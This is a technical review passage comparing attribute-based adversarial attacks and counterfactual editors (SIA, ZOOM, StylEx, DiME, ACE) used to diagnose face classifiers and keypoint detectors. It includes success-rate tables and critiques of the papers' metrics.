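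Luo and colleagues still prefer the joint search because it takes one pass over the faces instead of 15. It can also find combinations of edits that matter together. For example, a face might keep its label after any single edit but lose it when lipstick, hair colour and bangs all change a little. The agreement between the two maps suggests that lipstick and beard don't rank highest merely because of how attributes interact in a joint search. They report this comparison only for the gender classifier.

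### How often the attack succeeds

At the smallest pixel budget, SIA fools both classifiers more often than PGD does:

| Pixel budget | Target classifier | PGD success (%) | SIA success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5/255 | eyeglasses | 49.9 | 68.2 |
| 1.5/255 | perceived gender | 65.3 | 88.2 |
| 2/255 | eyeglasses | 87.8 | 94.8 |
| 2/255 | perceived gender | 87.2 | 92.4 |
| 4/255 | eyeglasses | 99.9 | 100.0 |
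| 4/255 | perceived gender | 97.4 | 98.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that SIA performs comparably to traditional attacks with smaller perturbations. The comparison can't support this because the attacks have different budgets. PGD may only change the pixels by up to 1.5/255, while SIA may change them by that much and also has a second budget for the attributes.

The SIA picture can therefore differ from the original by much more than 1.5 brightness steps. The image quality measurements that Luo and colleagues report for 200 iterations imply a typical difference of about 5 steps. With a limit of 4 steps, PGD fools the eyeglasses classifier on nearly every face. Raising PGD's limit from 1.5 to 2 steps increases its success rate on eyeglasses by 38 percentage points, twice SIA's advantage over PGD at 1.5 steps.

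In one respect the comparison is unfair to SIA. PGD's noise goes straight into the target model, while SIA's has to pass through AttGAN first. An ablation, in which Luo and colleagues switched off parts of the attack, shows how much this costs. These are success rates in per cent at a pixel budget of 1.5/255:

| What the attack changes | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Age | Sideburns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
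| Nothing (AttGAN redraws the face) | 0.02 | 3.49 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| Pixels only | 1.83 | 13.58 | 6.10 | 12.51 |
| Pixels, plus attributes for the first 20 iterations | 18.25 | 26.54 | 30.16 | 22.46 |
| Attributes only | 32.67 | 83.59 | 90.90 | 67.97 |
| Attributes, plus pixels for the first 20 iterations | 44.26 | 79.82 | 85.98 | 70.65 |
| Both throughout | 68.20 | 90.51 | 90.38 | 87.08 |

In the first row, redrawing the face without any edit fools the classifier on only 0.02 per cent of faces, so blur and other reconstruction errors can't explain the attack's success with eyeglasses. This is a cleaner control than the random edits used by Joshi and colleagues, which combined the effects of the editor and the edits.

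Changing only the pixels raises the success rate to 1.83 per cent. PGD reaches 49.9 per cent with the same pixel budget, so most of the noise that works on the classifier directly is lost when AttGAN redraws the image. Changing only the attributes gives 32.67 per cent, and changing both gives 68.20, about twice the sum of the separate rates. The combined rate can exceed the sum because two changes that fail separately may succeed together. If a pixel change and an attribute change each lower the probability of the correct answer from 95 to about 80 per cent, neither counts as a success, but together they may take it below one half.

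Pixel changes don't help against the age classifier, where the attack succeeds on 90.9 per cent of faces with attributes alone and on 90.4 per cent with both. The high rates for goatees and sideburns are weaker evidence of real errors. Neither is among AttGAN's 15 attributes, so SIA can't hold them fixed, and an attack that removes a man's beard may also remove his goatee, in which case the classifier is right to output "no goatee". AttGAN does have an eyeglasses attribute, which SIA holds nearly fixed, so the eyeglasses results are better evidence.

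The third row is also odd, because 20 iterations at the stated step size can move an attribute by at most 0.02, yet this raises success on eyeglasses from 1.83 to 18.25 per cent. Either the classifier is extremely sensitive to invisible changes, or the attribute steps were larger than stated.

### Other attacks on the eyeglasses classifier

Luo and colleagues also ran three earlier attacks on the eyeglasses classifier. They tested SPT on the first 2,000 CelebA test images, with the same 15 attributes and the same nominal step size as SIA. SPT succeeded on 22.9 per cent of faces after 200 iterations, compared with 32.67 per cent for SIA when it changed only attributes. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed steps. But part of it comes from the step size, because with steps 16 times larger, SPT reached about 30 per cent within 100 iterations and stayed there. The two attacks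 also ran on different images.

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 9.1 to 52.6 per cent of the same 2,000 test images, depending on how tightly Luo and colleagues constrained it. The success rate was still rising at the loosest setting they tried. Joshi and colleagues had fooled their own gender classifier on every face with this attack, so the 52.6 per cent probably reflects Luo and colleagues' settings more than the attack's strength.

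The third attack, Face-Manifold, changes faces that StyleGAN generates, so Luo and colleagues tested it on 2,000 generated faces instead of CelebA photographs. It can change the style code, which sets the general look of the face, and the noise inputs, which add fine random detail. At the smallest style step, it fooled the eyeglasses classifier on 2.5 per cent of faces by changing style alone, and on 100 per cent when it also changed the noise at a moderate step size. The attack is supposed to keep faces realistic, but it succeeded mainly by changing the noise, and Luo and colleagues note that stronger noise makes the pictures considerably worse. The 2.5 per cent is weak evidence that the classifier is robust to style changes, because larger style steps made the attack less successful, which suggests that the search was working badly.

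### How much the pictures change

Luo and colleagues compared the images from SIA and SPT on two standard measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel difference on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and each extra 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared difference. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. Higher is better on both. After 200 iterations, the results were:

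| Step size | Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | SPT | 19.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.25/255 | SIA, attributes only | 31.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.25/255 | SIA, attributes and pixels | 33.9 | 0.97 |
| 4/255 | SPT | 13.6 | 0.62 |
| 4/255 | SIA, attributes only | 20.2 | 0.80 |
| 4/255 | SIA, attributes and pixels | 25.8 | 0.89 |

At the smaller step size, the typical pixel difference is about 27 brightness levels for SPT and 5 for the full version of SIA. Both measures give higher scores to images closer to the picture before the attack, so an attack that changed nothing would get a perfect score. They are weak evidence of whether an edited face looks like a photograph of a real person, and Luo and colleagues didn't ask viewers to judge that.

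Still, the fixed steps seem to help. With the larger step size, SPT fooled the eyeglasses classifier on about 30 per cent of faces, at a PSNR of 13.6. With the smaller step size, SIA reached a slightly higher rate by editing attributes alone, and it altered the pictures far less, at a PSNR of 31.2.

SIA's pictures change less when the attack can also alter the pixels, but the reason is less obvious. Luo and colleagues say the pixel changes prevent exaggerated attribute edits. That could happen if the pixel changes cause some of the increase in loss, so that the attribute gradients change direction more often and the attributes end up closer to where they started. Luo and colleagues didn't test this directly.

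### A longer attribute list

A map can only show sensitivity to attributes that the editor can change. If the editor has no attribute for nose shape, the map will have no bar for it, even if the classifier depends heavily on nose shape. Luo and colleagues tried a second AttGAN with 20 attributes. They dropped eight of the original 15, including lipstick, eyeglasses, age and perceived gender, because these either overlapped with other attributes or were what a target classifier predicted. They added 13, including narrow eyes, big nose, big lips, rosy cheeks, receding hairline, goatee and heavy makeup.

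Against the classifier for "attractive", the 20-attribute version succeeded more often and in fewer iterations. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the larger space of edits. However, the two lists share only seven attributes, so the experiment changed which attributes were available as well as how many. Heavy makeup alone might account for much of the gain, if CelebA's labellers tended to call people wearing it attractive. The gain in final success rate is also modest. *Vision Model Diagnosis* (Luo, 2023), the master's thesis that also describes these experiments, plots success against pixel budget with a success axis that runs only from 90 to 100 per cent.

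### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

Luo and colleagues first submitted the paper in May 2022 and published it in March 2023, so its maps describe ResNet50 classifiers of that period. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of SIA on a current face classifier or a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text.

The closest recent experiment is in Goldwasser and Hooker's *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They find a code from which StyleGAN3 redraws the photograph, then move the code along the gradient until the classifier's probability rises above 0.75, or falls below 0.25 if it started above 0.5. Because the attack changes this code rather than attribute values, a separate linear predictor for each attribute rates the face before and after, and the difference is that attribute's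 score. If the lipstick predictor's output goes from 0.1 to 0.8, the score for lipstick is 0.7. The scores keep their signs, so the chart also shows whether adding or removing an attribute moves the classifier towards a given answer.

Goldwasser and Hooker found that, on average over 100 faces, their gender classifier associates makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows with women and facial hair with men, much like the SIA map. They used a different method and a newer editor, but not a stronger target model, since their classifiers are small five-layer networks. They also address a slightly different question, because they don't hold perceived gender fixed. The attack may turn a picture of a woman into a convincing picture of a man without lipstick. The classifier is then right to change its answer, and the lipstick score describes how the face changed without exposing an error. They also found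 a case where the attack cut a person's hair short and the chart didn't show the change, because CelebA has no label for hair length.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) tested a classifier closer to a vision-language model. It predicted age using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The paper worked in the opposite direction from SIA, using a diffusion model to make a chosen edit, such as adding glasses, and then measuring how much the classifier's score changed. Makeup, fuller lips and hairbands made the classifier score faces as younger, while glasses and facial hair made it score them as older. Changing the lip colour or the eye makeup alone had little effect, but changing both made the score much younger, which supports searching over attributes jointly.

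More recent tests of vision-language models don't measure sensitivity to lipstick, beard or glasses in a way that could be compared with the SIA maps. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) trained a classifier on top of CLIP and found that skin and hair contributed most to its output, but it scored regions of the face instead of editing attributes. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited real photographs, but it varied race and gender and asked for everything else to change as little as possible.

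## Which edits make keypoint detectors fail?

SIA only needs a loss to raise, so Luo and colleagues could also use it on keypoint detectors. They found that moustaches and eyeglasses disturb these detectors a lot, while hair colour has little effect. But it's harder to tell whether such a result reveals an error than it is with a classifier, because some edits move the points the detector has to find and others hide them.

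### From heatmaps to points

*Landmark Breaker* (2021) is a pixel attack meant to obstruct deepfake creation. It uses the common term "heatmap" for the grid of probabilities that a detector outputs for each keypoint. The detector places the keypoint where the probability is highest.

A keypoint detector outputs positions, not a label, so the attacker tries to increase the distance between the predicted and correct points, or to pull the predicted points towards chosen places. The tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. An eye corner that is one pixel off is good enough for most purposes, but one that is 20 pixels off is not. The attack also has to move many points at once, because moving one of 98 points by 10 pixels raises the average error by only about 0.1 pixels.

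### Three losses for attacking a detector

SIA raises the mean squared difference between the predicted heatmaps and the correct ones. A correct heatmap is usually a small blob centred on the annotated point. Suppose one row is 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, followed by zeros. If the predicted blob is one cell off, the squared differences add up to 1. At two cells they add up to 2.5. At three cells the blobs no longer overlap and the sum is 3, so the attack can't raise the loss by moving the blob further. If the blob stays in place but all its scores halve, the sum is 0.375, although the predicted point hasn't moved. The loss can therefore rise either because points move or because peaks weaken.

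*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), a later paper from the same group, lowers a loss instead. It draws a set of random points $p$ and minimises the distance between them and the detector's output on the edited face:

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}\left(f(\hat{x}),\, p\right)$$

This works without annotations, which is useful because the method edits faces generated by StyleGAN. The drawback is that the search only accepts errors that move the prediction toward the random target. If the target lies 30 pixels to the right of a lip corner, an edit that pushes the predicted corner 10 pixels to the left causes a real error, but the loss increases because the distance is now 40 pixels. The paper describes a 98-point detector but gives no error figures for it.

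Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, chose specific wrong positions and used a loss called Houdini, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues had proposed in 2017. It addresses a problem with peaks: a small change to the image usually leaves the highest cell where it was, so the predicted position has no useful gradient. The scores do change smoothly, and Houdini uses them:

$$L = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{pred}} < \gamma\right] \cdot \ell(y_{\text{pred}}, y_{\text{target}})$$

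Here $s_{\text{pred}}$ is the detector's score for the points it currently predicts, $s_{\text{target}}$ is its score for the attacker's points, and $\ell$ is the distance between the two sets. The first factor is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds $s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{pred}}$. If the predicted points score 5, the target points score 3 and the distance is 10, the loss is 0.977 × 10, or about 9.8. Raising the target's score to 4.5 lowers the loss to 6.9, even though the peaks haven't moved.

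(The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order. The loss would then rise from 0.2 to 3.1 in this example, and an attack that minimised it would push the detector away from the target.)

### Real and synthetic training faces

Luo and colleagues trained two HR-Net keypoint detectors, one on real faces and one on computer-generated faces. The first used all 10,000 photographs in WFLW, with 98 annotated points per face. The second used the first 10,000 images of Microsoft's "Fake It" dataset, with 68 points per face. Luo and colleagues then computed a sensitivity map for each detector on the first 10,000 CelebA images.

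Both detectors were very sensitive to moustaches and eyeglasses, and not very sensitive to hair colour or perceived gender. However, the caption of the paper's opening illustration lists moustaches and pale skin instead, and pale skin also appears among the edits in the example pictures.

Luo and colleagues expected this result because the points crowd around the eyes and mouth, so changes there affect more of them. The layouts partly support this, since the eyes and mouth have 32 points in the usual 68-point layout and 38 in WFLW's, which puts another 33 on the outline of the face. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because lipstick also changes the mouth region and Luo and colleagues don't single it out. Glasses and moustaches also cover nearby points, which lipstick doesn't do.

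They also report that the detector trained on synthetic faces is slightly more sensitive than the one trained on real faces. The published charts can't show this, because the bars in each chart add up to 100 per cent however sensitive the detector is overall. The two detectors also locate different numbers of points, so a difference in sensitivity might not come from the training images.

In the supplement, Luo and colleagues conclude that detectors are more robust than classifiers to attribute changes, because the edits in the detector examples look larger. This is hard to accept, since under their own sensitivity measure a larger edit is a sign of a more sensitive model. The conclusion would make sense if the search stopped as soon as the model failed, because a larger edit would then mean that it took more change to make the model fail. But SIA runs for a fixed number of steps, and Luo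 and colleagues don't define a point of failure for detectors.

### Points that move and points that disappear

A keypoint detector doesn't predict an attribute, so SIA doesn't need to hold one fixed and can change all 15, including smiling and an open mouth, which both move the lips.

Suppose an edit opens the mouth and moves ten of 98 keypoints down by 8 pixels, but the tester still compares the detector's output with the original annotation. A detector that follows the points perfectly has an average error of about 0.8 pixels, while one that misses the change and leaves the points where they were has an error of zero. The better detector therefore scores worse, and its sensitivity bar for an open mouth may be higher. The tester could avoid this by annotating the edited faces again, but doing so for 10,000 faces would remove much of the convenience of an automatic test.

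CelebA gives five annotated points per face, while the detectors output 68 or 98. Luo and colleagues don't state where the correct positions for the other points came from. They may have used each detector's output on the unedited photograph, in which case the loss measures how far the edit moves that output, whether or not it was right to begin with.

Glasses and moustaches cause a different problem because they can cover keypoints. An eye corner behind a dark lens has not moved, so the old annotation is still correct and a misplaced point is an error. But the corner is no longer visible, so a human annotator would have to guess too. Such a failure shows that the detector guesses badly when part of the face is covered. That is useful to know, but a developer would be more concerned if the detector misplaced an eye corner plainly visible through clear glass. The SIA map combines both cases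 in one bar.

The clearest evidence comes from edits that should neither move nor hide a point, such as changes to hair colour or skin tone. Reassuringly, hair colour had little effect on either detector in the SIA result. Pale skin is more worrying, if the example pictures are representative.

### Rotating the eyes and emptying the face

Qiu and colleagues attacked another detector, the Face Alignment Network (FAN), which outputs 68 points. They used StarGAN to edit one attribute at a time, and then searched for a mixture of the original and edited faces' internal features that would mislead the detector. They set two tasks, each with up to 2,000 search steps per image:

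- In "Rotating Eyes", the attack tries to make the detector place the eyes where they would be after a counter-clockwise turn of 90 degrees.
- In "Out of Region", it tries to push every predicted point out of a box in the middle of the picture.

The results below are percentages, and lower numbers mean a more successful attack. The last column gives each edit's likely effect on the true keypoints.

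| Attribute edited | Rotating Eyes: distance from target | Out of Region: points still in the box | Effect on the true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 28.04 | 45.98 | none |
| Eyeglasses | 8.58 | 7.51 | hides points around the eyes |
| Pale skin | 10.72 | 13.51 | none |
| Rosy cheeks | 13.24 | 16.65 | none |
| Blond hair | – | 17.42 | none |
| Bangs | 15.99 | 20.03 | hides the eyebrows |
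| Young | 17.28 | 23.04 | may reshape the face |
| Smiling | 19.21 | 25.44 | moves the lips |
| Arched eyebrows | 23.42 | 33.85 | moves the eyebrows |

The column headings differ from the paper's definitions because those definitions don't fit its numbers. Qiu and colleagues define the first measure as the average distance between the predicted and true points, divided by the square root of the area of the face's bounding box. An error of 28 per cent on unedited photographs would then mean the detector hardly worked. The figure makes sense as the distance to the rotated target, probably averaged over only the 12 eye points. If the average covered all 68 points, each eye point would have to travel about 1.6 times the size of the face. They define the second measure as the share of points outside the box. But the attack pushes points out of the box and they mark lower values as better, so the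 numbers must be the share still inside.

When the attack adds or removes glasses, it moves the detected keypoints 69 per cent of the way to the rotated eyes and leaves only 7.5 per cent of the points in the box. When it edits arched eyebrows, it moves them 16 per cent of the way and leaves a third in the box.

Outdated annotations can't explain these results. The two edits that are sure to move keypoints, smiling and arched eyebrows, are the least effective in both tasks. The targets are also too far from any real face for an edit to make them correct. For example, smiling doesn't rotate the eyes by 90 degrees. Qiu and colleagues therefore largely avoid the problem that affects SIA's results for smiling and open mouths.

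Pale skin is the most interesting result because it is almost as effective as glasses, yet leaves every point visible and in place. SIA's example pictures suggest the same effect with a different editor, detector and loss. But this is weaker evidence of a dependence on skin tone than it seems, because an edit's effectiveness may depend mostly on how much of the picture it changes. The seven attributes with results for both tasks rank in exactly the same order in each, although one task concerns only the eyes and the other the whole face. The attack mixes features from the original and edited faces, so it can change the picture most where the two differ. Making the skin paler changes the whole face, while arching the eyebrows changes two narrow strips.

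The mixture has far more adjustable values than a single attribute setting, so an attack can produce patterns that no ordinary change of hair or skin would. This could also explain why blond hair helped push more than half of the points out of the box, when SIA's detectors hardly reacted to hair colour. To find out whether pale skin itself is the cause, a tester could measure the detector's error on faces that StarGAN has made paler without searching for an attack. Qiu and colleagues don't report this for keypoints.

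### Beards, old age and missing teeth

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, 2024) tested a detector trained on the "Fake It" images without choosing the attributes in advance. Their attack edits an image to pull the detector's output towards randomly transformed versions of the correct points, and CLIP then matches phrases to the edits. The best matches were "beard" (0.095), "elderly" (0.075) and "missing teeth" (0.073). These scores measure how well a phrase describes the edit, so they don't show how far the points moved or which change moved them.

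The result agrees with SIA's on facial hair, but a beard hides the jawline and sometimes the edge of the lips. Missing teeth are visible only when the mouth is open, so this edit has probably moved the lips. The attack checks that CLIP still recognises the same kind of object after the edit, but this wouldn't catch an opened mouth, because the object is still a face. Wang and colleagues also mention wrinkles and freckled skin in the edited pictures. Freckles are clearer evidence than wrinkles because they don't move the keypoints, whereas wrinkles may come with an older face shape.

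This appears to be the most recent test of a keypoint detector under attribute edits, though researchers are still developing detectors. *FAHCD-Net* (2026) still uses heatmaps, which it combines with a diffusion model. *OccFace* (2026) addresses covered faces and estimates each point's position and visibility. With such visibility labels, a tester could add glasses to a face and report the error separately for the eye corners that the frames cover and those still in view.

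## Can a model be tested on attributes that nobody has labelled?

Every edit in SIA's maps comes from CelebA's list of 40 attributes, because AttGAN can only learn an attribute from photographs labelled for it. A developer who wanted to test freckles would have to pay people to check up to 202,599 photographs for them. AttGAN's attribute vector has a fixed length, so the developer would also have to retrain it with one more entry. The new labels might be poor, since annotators often disagree about attributes such as pale skin. The linear-classifier method for finding attribute directions in StyleGAN also needs labels, to train the attribute predictor it starts with.

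### Describing the attribute in words

Luo and colleagues removed the need for attribute labels in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, their follow-up to SIA. The user of their method, ZOOM, types a list of attributes, and CLIP connects the words to the picture. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to that of a caption that fits it.

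ZOOM turns a phrase into an edit in three steps, much as an earlier text-driven editor called StyleCLIP does:

1. CLIP embeds a neutral phrase, such as "a face", and a phrase with the attribute added, such as "a face with bushy eyebrows". Subtracting the first embedding from the second gives a direction in CLIP's space.
2. StyleGAN has thousands of style coordinates, which control the look of the picture at each layer. Shifting one coordinate on many generated faces shows in which direction it moves the embedding of the picture, on average.
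3. The edit combines the coordinates that move the picture's embedding in the same direction as the words. It leaves out those whose agreement with the words falls below a threshold.

The dot product of the two directions measures how well they agree. Suppose CLIP's space had only two dimensions and the phrase gave the direction (0.8, 0.6). A coordinate that moves the picture's embedding along (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, and one that moves it along (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. With a threshold of 0.2, the edit changes the first coordinate and leaves the second as it was. Without a threshold, hundreds of weakly related coordinates could add up and change the rest of the face.

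Each phrase now has a direction in style space. ZOOM starts from a face that StyleGAN has generated and searches over the edit strengths, one number per phrase, to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

- The adversarial loss falls as the target model's output moves towards the wrong answer.
- The structural loss rises as the edited picture departs from the structure of the original.
- The attribute consistency loss rises if the edit changes the attribute that the target model predicts. For an eyeglasses classifier, CLIP checks that a face without glasses still has none.

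SIA can hold an attribute fixed only if AttGAN has an entry for it, which is why its results for goatees and sideburns are hard to interpret. CLIP can be used to check anything the user can put into words, but the check can be wrong.

To produce a sensitivity map, ZOOM optimises each attribute alone and records how much the target model's probability changes. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the face $x$ after the search has changed only attribute $i$, the score is

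$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)|\,\right]$$

If the predicted probability of eyeglasses goes from 0.10 to 0.55 on one face and from 0.95 to 0.80 on another, the changes are 0.45 and 0.15, and the score is their average, 0.30. ZOOM's bars show the effect on the classifier's output, whereas SIA's show only how far an attribute value moved.

Luo and colleagues found that an eyeglasses classifier reacted most to bushy eyebrows. In SIA's map of an eyeglasses classifier, lipstick and age stood out instead, although AttGAN can edit eyebrows too. The two methods use different editors, faces and scores, so neither result refutes the other. The eyebrow result is plausible, because thick eyebrows put a dark band where the top of a frame would be. That resemblance also makes eyebrows difficult for the consistency check, because if the edit draws something a little like a frame and CLIP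 still finds no glasses, the map counts a partly correct response as a weakness.

As Luo and colleagues added three attributes to the search, the flip rate for a perceived-age classifier (the share of faces on which the edit changes the classifier's answer) rose from 61.95 to 90.96 per cent. Joshi and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they added attributes to their attack. A user of ZOOM can add attributes by typing a few more words, while a user of AttGAN has to retrain the editor. Luo and colleagues also report a test with planted biases, a user study and retraining experiments.

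ZOOM can't find an attribute that its user hasn't thought of. Wang and colleagues, who include several of its developers, later objected that relying on text from the user brings in the user's biases and gaps in knowledge. Few people would think to type "missing teeth", one of the phrases that the Wang group's method matched to a keypoint detector's failures.

### Finding the attribute first and naming it afterwards

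*Explaining in Style* (Oran Lang and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced StylEx, a method that first searches for style coordinates that affect a classifier and only then has people look at the edited pictures and name what they see.

An ordinary StyleGAN learns to draw realistic pictures, and nothing in its training rewards it for including the details that a particular classifier responds to. StylEx therefore trains a StyleGAN2 together with the target classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. An encoder turns a photograph into a code. The generator receives this code and the classifier's output for the photograph, and has to redraw the picture. Training lowers the sum of four losses:

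$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first two are standard in StyleGAN2 and keep the pictures realistic and the generator well behaved. The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ compares the redrawn picture with the original. The classifier loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the classifier's output on the redrawn picture from its output on the original. If the classifier gives "old" a probability of 0.9 on the original but only 0.6 on the redrawn picture, the loss is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.31. The generator can reduce this loss only by restoring whatever the classifier responded to.

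The search, called AttFind, then goes through the style coordinates. To find out what makes an age classifier answer "young", for example, it takes a set of faces that the classifier labels "old" and does the following:

1. It shifts every coordinate up and down on every face and records the change in the classifier's score for "young".
2. It averages these changes over the faces. If a coordinate raises the average score in both directions, AttFind discards it as inconsistent.
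3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. It removes the faces on which that one change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

Suppose there are four faces. Coordinate A raises the score by 3, 3, 0 and 0, coordinate B by 2, 2, 1 and 0, and coordinate C by 0, 0, 2 and 2. The averages are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.0, so AttFind selects A first. If any rise above 1.5 counts as large, AttFind then removes the first two faces. On the remaining two, C averages 2 and B only 0.5, so C comes second even though B had the larger initial average. The list therefore favours attributes that raise the score on different faces, and its order isn't a ranking by overall effect.

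Lang and colleagues tested whether users could recognise the coordinates. Each user watched two animations of one coordinate changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same change. Guessing would be right half the time. With the top six StylEx coordinates, users were right 96 per cent of the time for a perceived-gender classifier and 98 per cent for a perceived-age classifier. They were right 78 and 85 per cent of the time with coordinates that Lang and colleagues had chosen by an earlier method, which compares average coordinate values between the two classes.

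A different group of users described each change in one to four words. For the top coordinate of the perceived-age classifier, all of them used the word "glasses". All users had a word in common in their descriptions for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from the earlier method. People can evidently see what these coordinates do and agree on a name for them, but this agreement doesn't measure how strongly the classifier depends on them.

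To measure that dependence, Lang and colleagues changed up to ten of the top attributes on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped:

| Target classifier | Full StylEx (%) | AttFind with an ordinary StyleGAN2 (%) | Earlier selection method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9 | 93.0 | 16.9 |
| Perceived gender | 83.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
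| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training the generator with the classifier was necessary for the retinal photographs, because an ordinary StyleGAN2 generated only healthy eyes. On faces, this joint training added less than one percentage point. A developer who wants to test many face classifiers could therefore train one StyleGAN2 and run only AttFind on each classifier.

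The 93.9 per cent is not an error rate, because StylEx's edits can change the correct answer. After ten changes to an old person's face, the person may look young. Lang and colleagues say they want to explain what the classifier has learned, whether or not it is right.

### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. At each step it predicts a slightly cleaner version of a noisy picture, and many steps turn pure noise into a new face. To edit an existing photograph, the editor adds a moderate amount of noise and then uses the model to remove it. The pose and background remain, but finer details can change, and the classifier's gradient can influence how they change.

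Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced this idea in a method called DiME. At each step $t$, an ordinary diffusion model draws the next, cleaner picture from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. DiME shifts the mean against the gradient of a loss:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\ \Sigma(z_t)\right)$$

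DiME's loss falls as the classifier's output approaches the target answer, and rises as the picture departs from the original photograph. If the diffusion model predicts a value of 0.50 for a pixel, with a variance of 0.04, and the loss's gradient is 2, DiME draws the new value from around 0.42.

The target classifier learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy picture is unreliable. Before every step, DiME therefore uses the diffusion model to finish denoising the picture without guidance, and computes the gradient on this clean preview. It starts 60 steps from the end, so the first preview takes 60 steps, the next 59, and so on. The total is 1,830 runs of the diffusion network, consistent with the figure of about 1,800 per face that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

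The previews are worth the extra computation, because on a small test set the full method flipped the classifier's prediction on 97.9 per cent of faces, compared with 19.7 per cent when the gradient came from the noisy picture. Adding and removing noise without any guidance flipped 8.6 per cent, which is high for a control, since redrawing a face with AttGAN had fooled SIA's eyeglasses classifier on only 0.02 per cent of faces. In the main experiment, on CelebA classifiers, DiME flipped 97.6 per cent of predictions for "smiling" and 98.9 per cent for "young".

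*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), by the same researchers, connects the parts differently in a method called ACE. ACE runs PGD on the photograph itself, but passes each altered picture through the diffusion model before the classifier scores it. The diffusion model adds a little noise and then removes it, which also removes the faint patterns of an ordinary pixel attack, so only larger changes, such as a differently shaped mouth, influence the classifier. A penalty on the distance from the original keeps the change small, in place of a fixed limit. ACE then marks the pixels that changed most and redraws the face so that everything outside the marked area matches the photograph.

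These papers use "counterfactual image" for any edited picture that flips the classifier's answer, even if the edit also changes the correct answer, as adding a smile does for a smile classifier. The flip rates therefore measure how well the editor works and don't count the classifier's errors. To find an error, someone has to look through the pictures for edits that shouldn't have changed the answer.

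Jeanneret and colleagues did this for two classifiers trained on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA. Many of the edits that changed "young" to "old" also added a frown. When the researchers photographed someone with and without a frown in the same setting, the age classifier's answer changed. The smile edits often showed high cheekbones and red cheeks. The smile classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as "smiling" when they weren't, and red makeup on the cheeks made it more confident.

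The frown is the clearest success so far in finding an attribute that CelebA does not label. The final test pictures are real photographs, so doubts about the editor don't apply to them. However, each result comes from a handful of photographs, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

### Two ways to count unwanted changes

An edit that changes many attributes makes it hard to tell which one the classifier responded to. DiME's evaluation uses a separate network, called the oracle, to predict CelebA's attributes before and after the edit. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is the average number of oracle predictions that change. An edit that changes only the smile should score 1. On CelebA, DiME scored 3.72 for smile edits and 3.13 for age edits, so roughly two or three other attributes also changed on average.

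Jeanneret and colleagues argue that a low MNAC can be misleading. Smiling goes together with several other labels in CelebA, and a classifier may have learned to rely on them. An editor that reveals this has to change several attributes and gets a worse score than one that changes only the mouth. They propose a second measure, the correlation difference (CD):

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a \left|c_{qa} - c^M_{qa}\right|$$

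Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in CelebA's labels, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between the editor's changes to them. If smiling has a correlation of 0.6 with high cheekbones and 0.1 with narrow eyes in the labels, and 0.4 and 0.3 in the edits, the CD is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A lower CD is better.

By this measure, DiME scores 2.30, barely better than the 2.36 of DiVE, an older method that edits a latent code. DiME had a clear lead by MNAC, with 3.72 against DiVE's 4.63.

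CD also has a weakness, which an ablation of ACE reveals. For smile edits, running the attacked pictures through the diffusion model once more, without the classifier, lowered their CD from 3.05 to 1.68 but barely changed their MNAC, from 3.48 to 3.43. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model captures how attributes depend on each other. If so, an editor can get a good CD by reproducing the correlations between attributes in celebrity photographs, whether or not the target classifier depends on them. Both measures also rely on an oracle trained on CelebA's labels, so they can't detect changes in attributes that CelebA doesn't label, such as frowning.

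### Faster editors that change less of the face

Later work has mostly tried to make these edits faster and more local. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) replaces DiME's long previews with a one-step estimate of the clean picture and limits the edit with a mask based on pixel differences. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-step estimate but bases the mask on the classifier's gradient. At each step, it allows changes only in the pixels with the largest gradients, the top 5 per cent for smile edits and the top 10 per cent for age edits.

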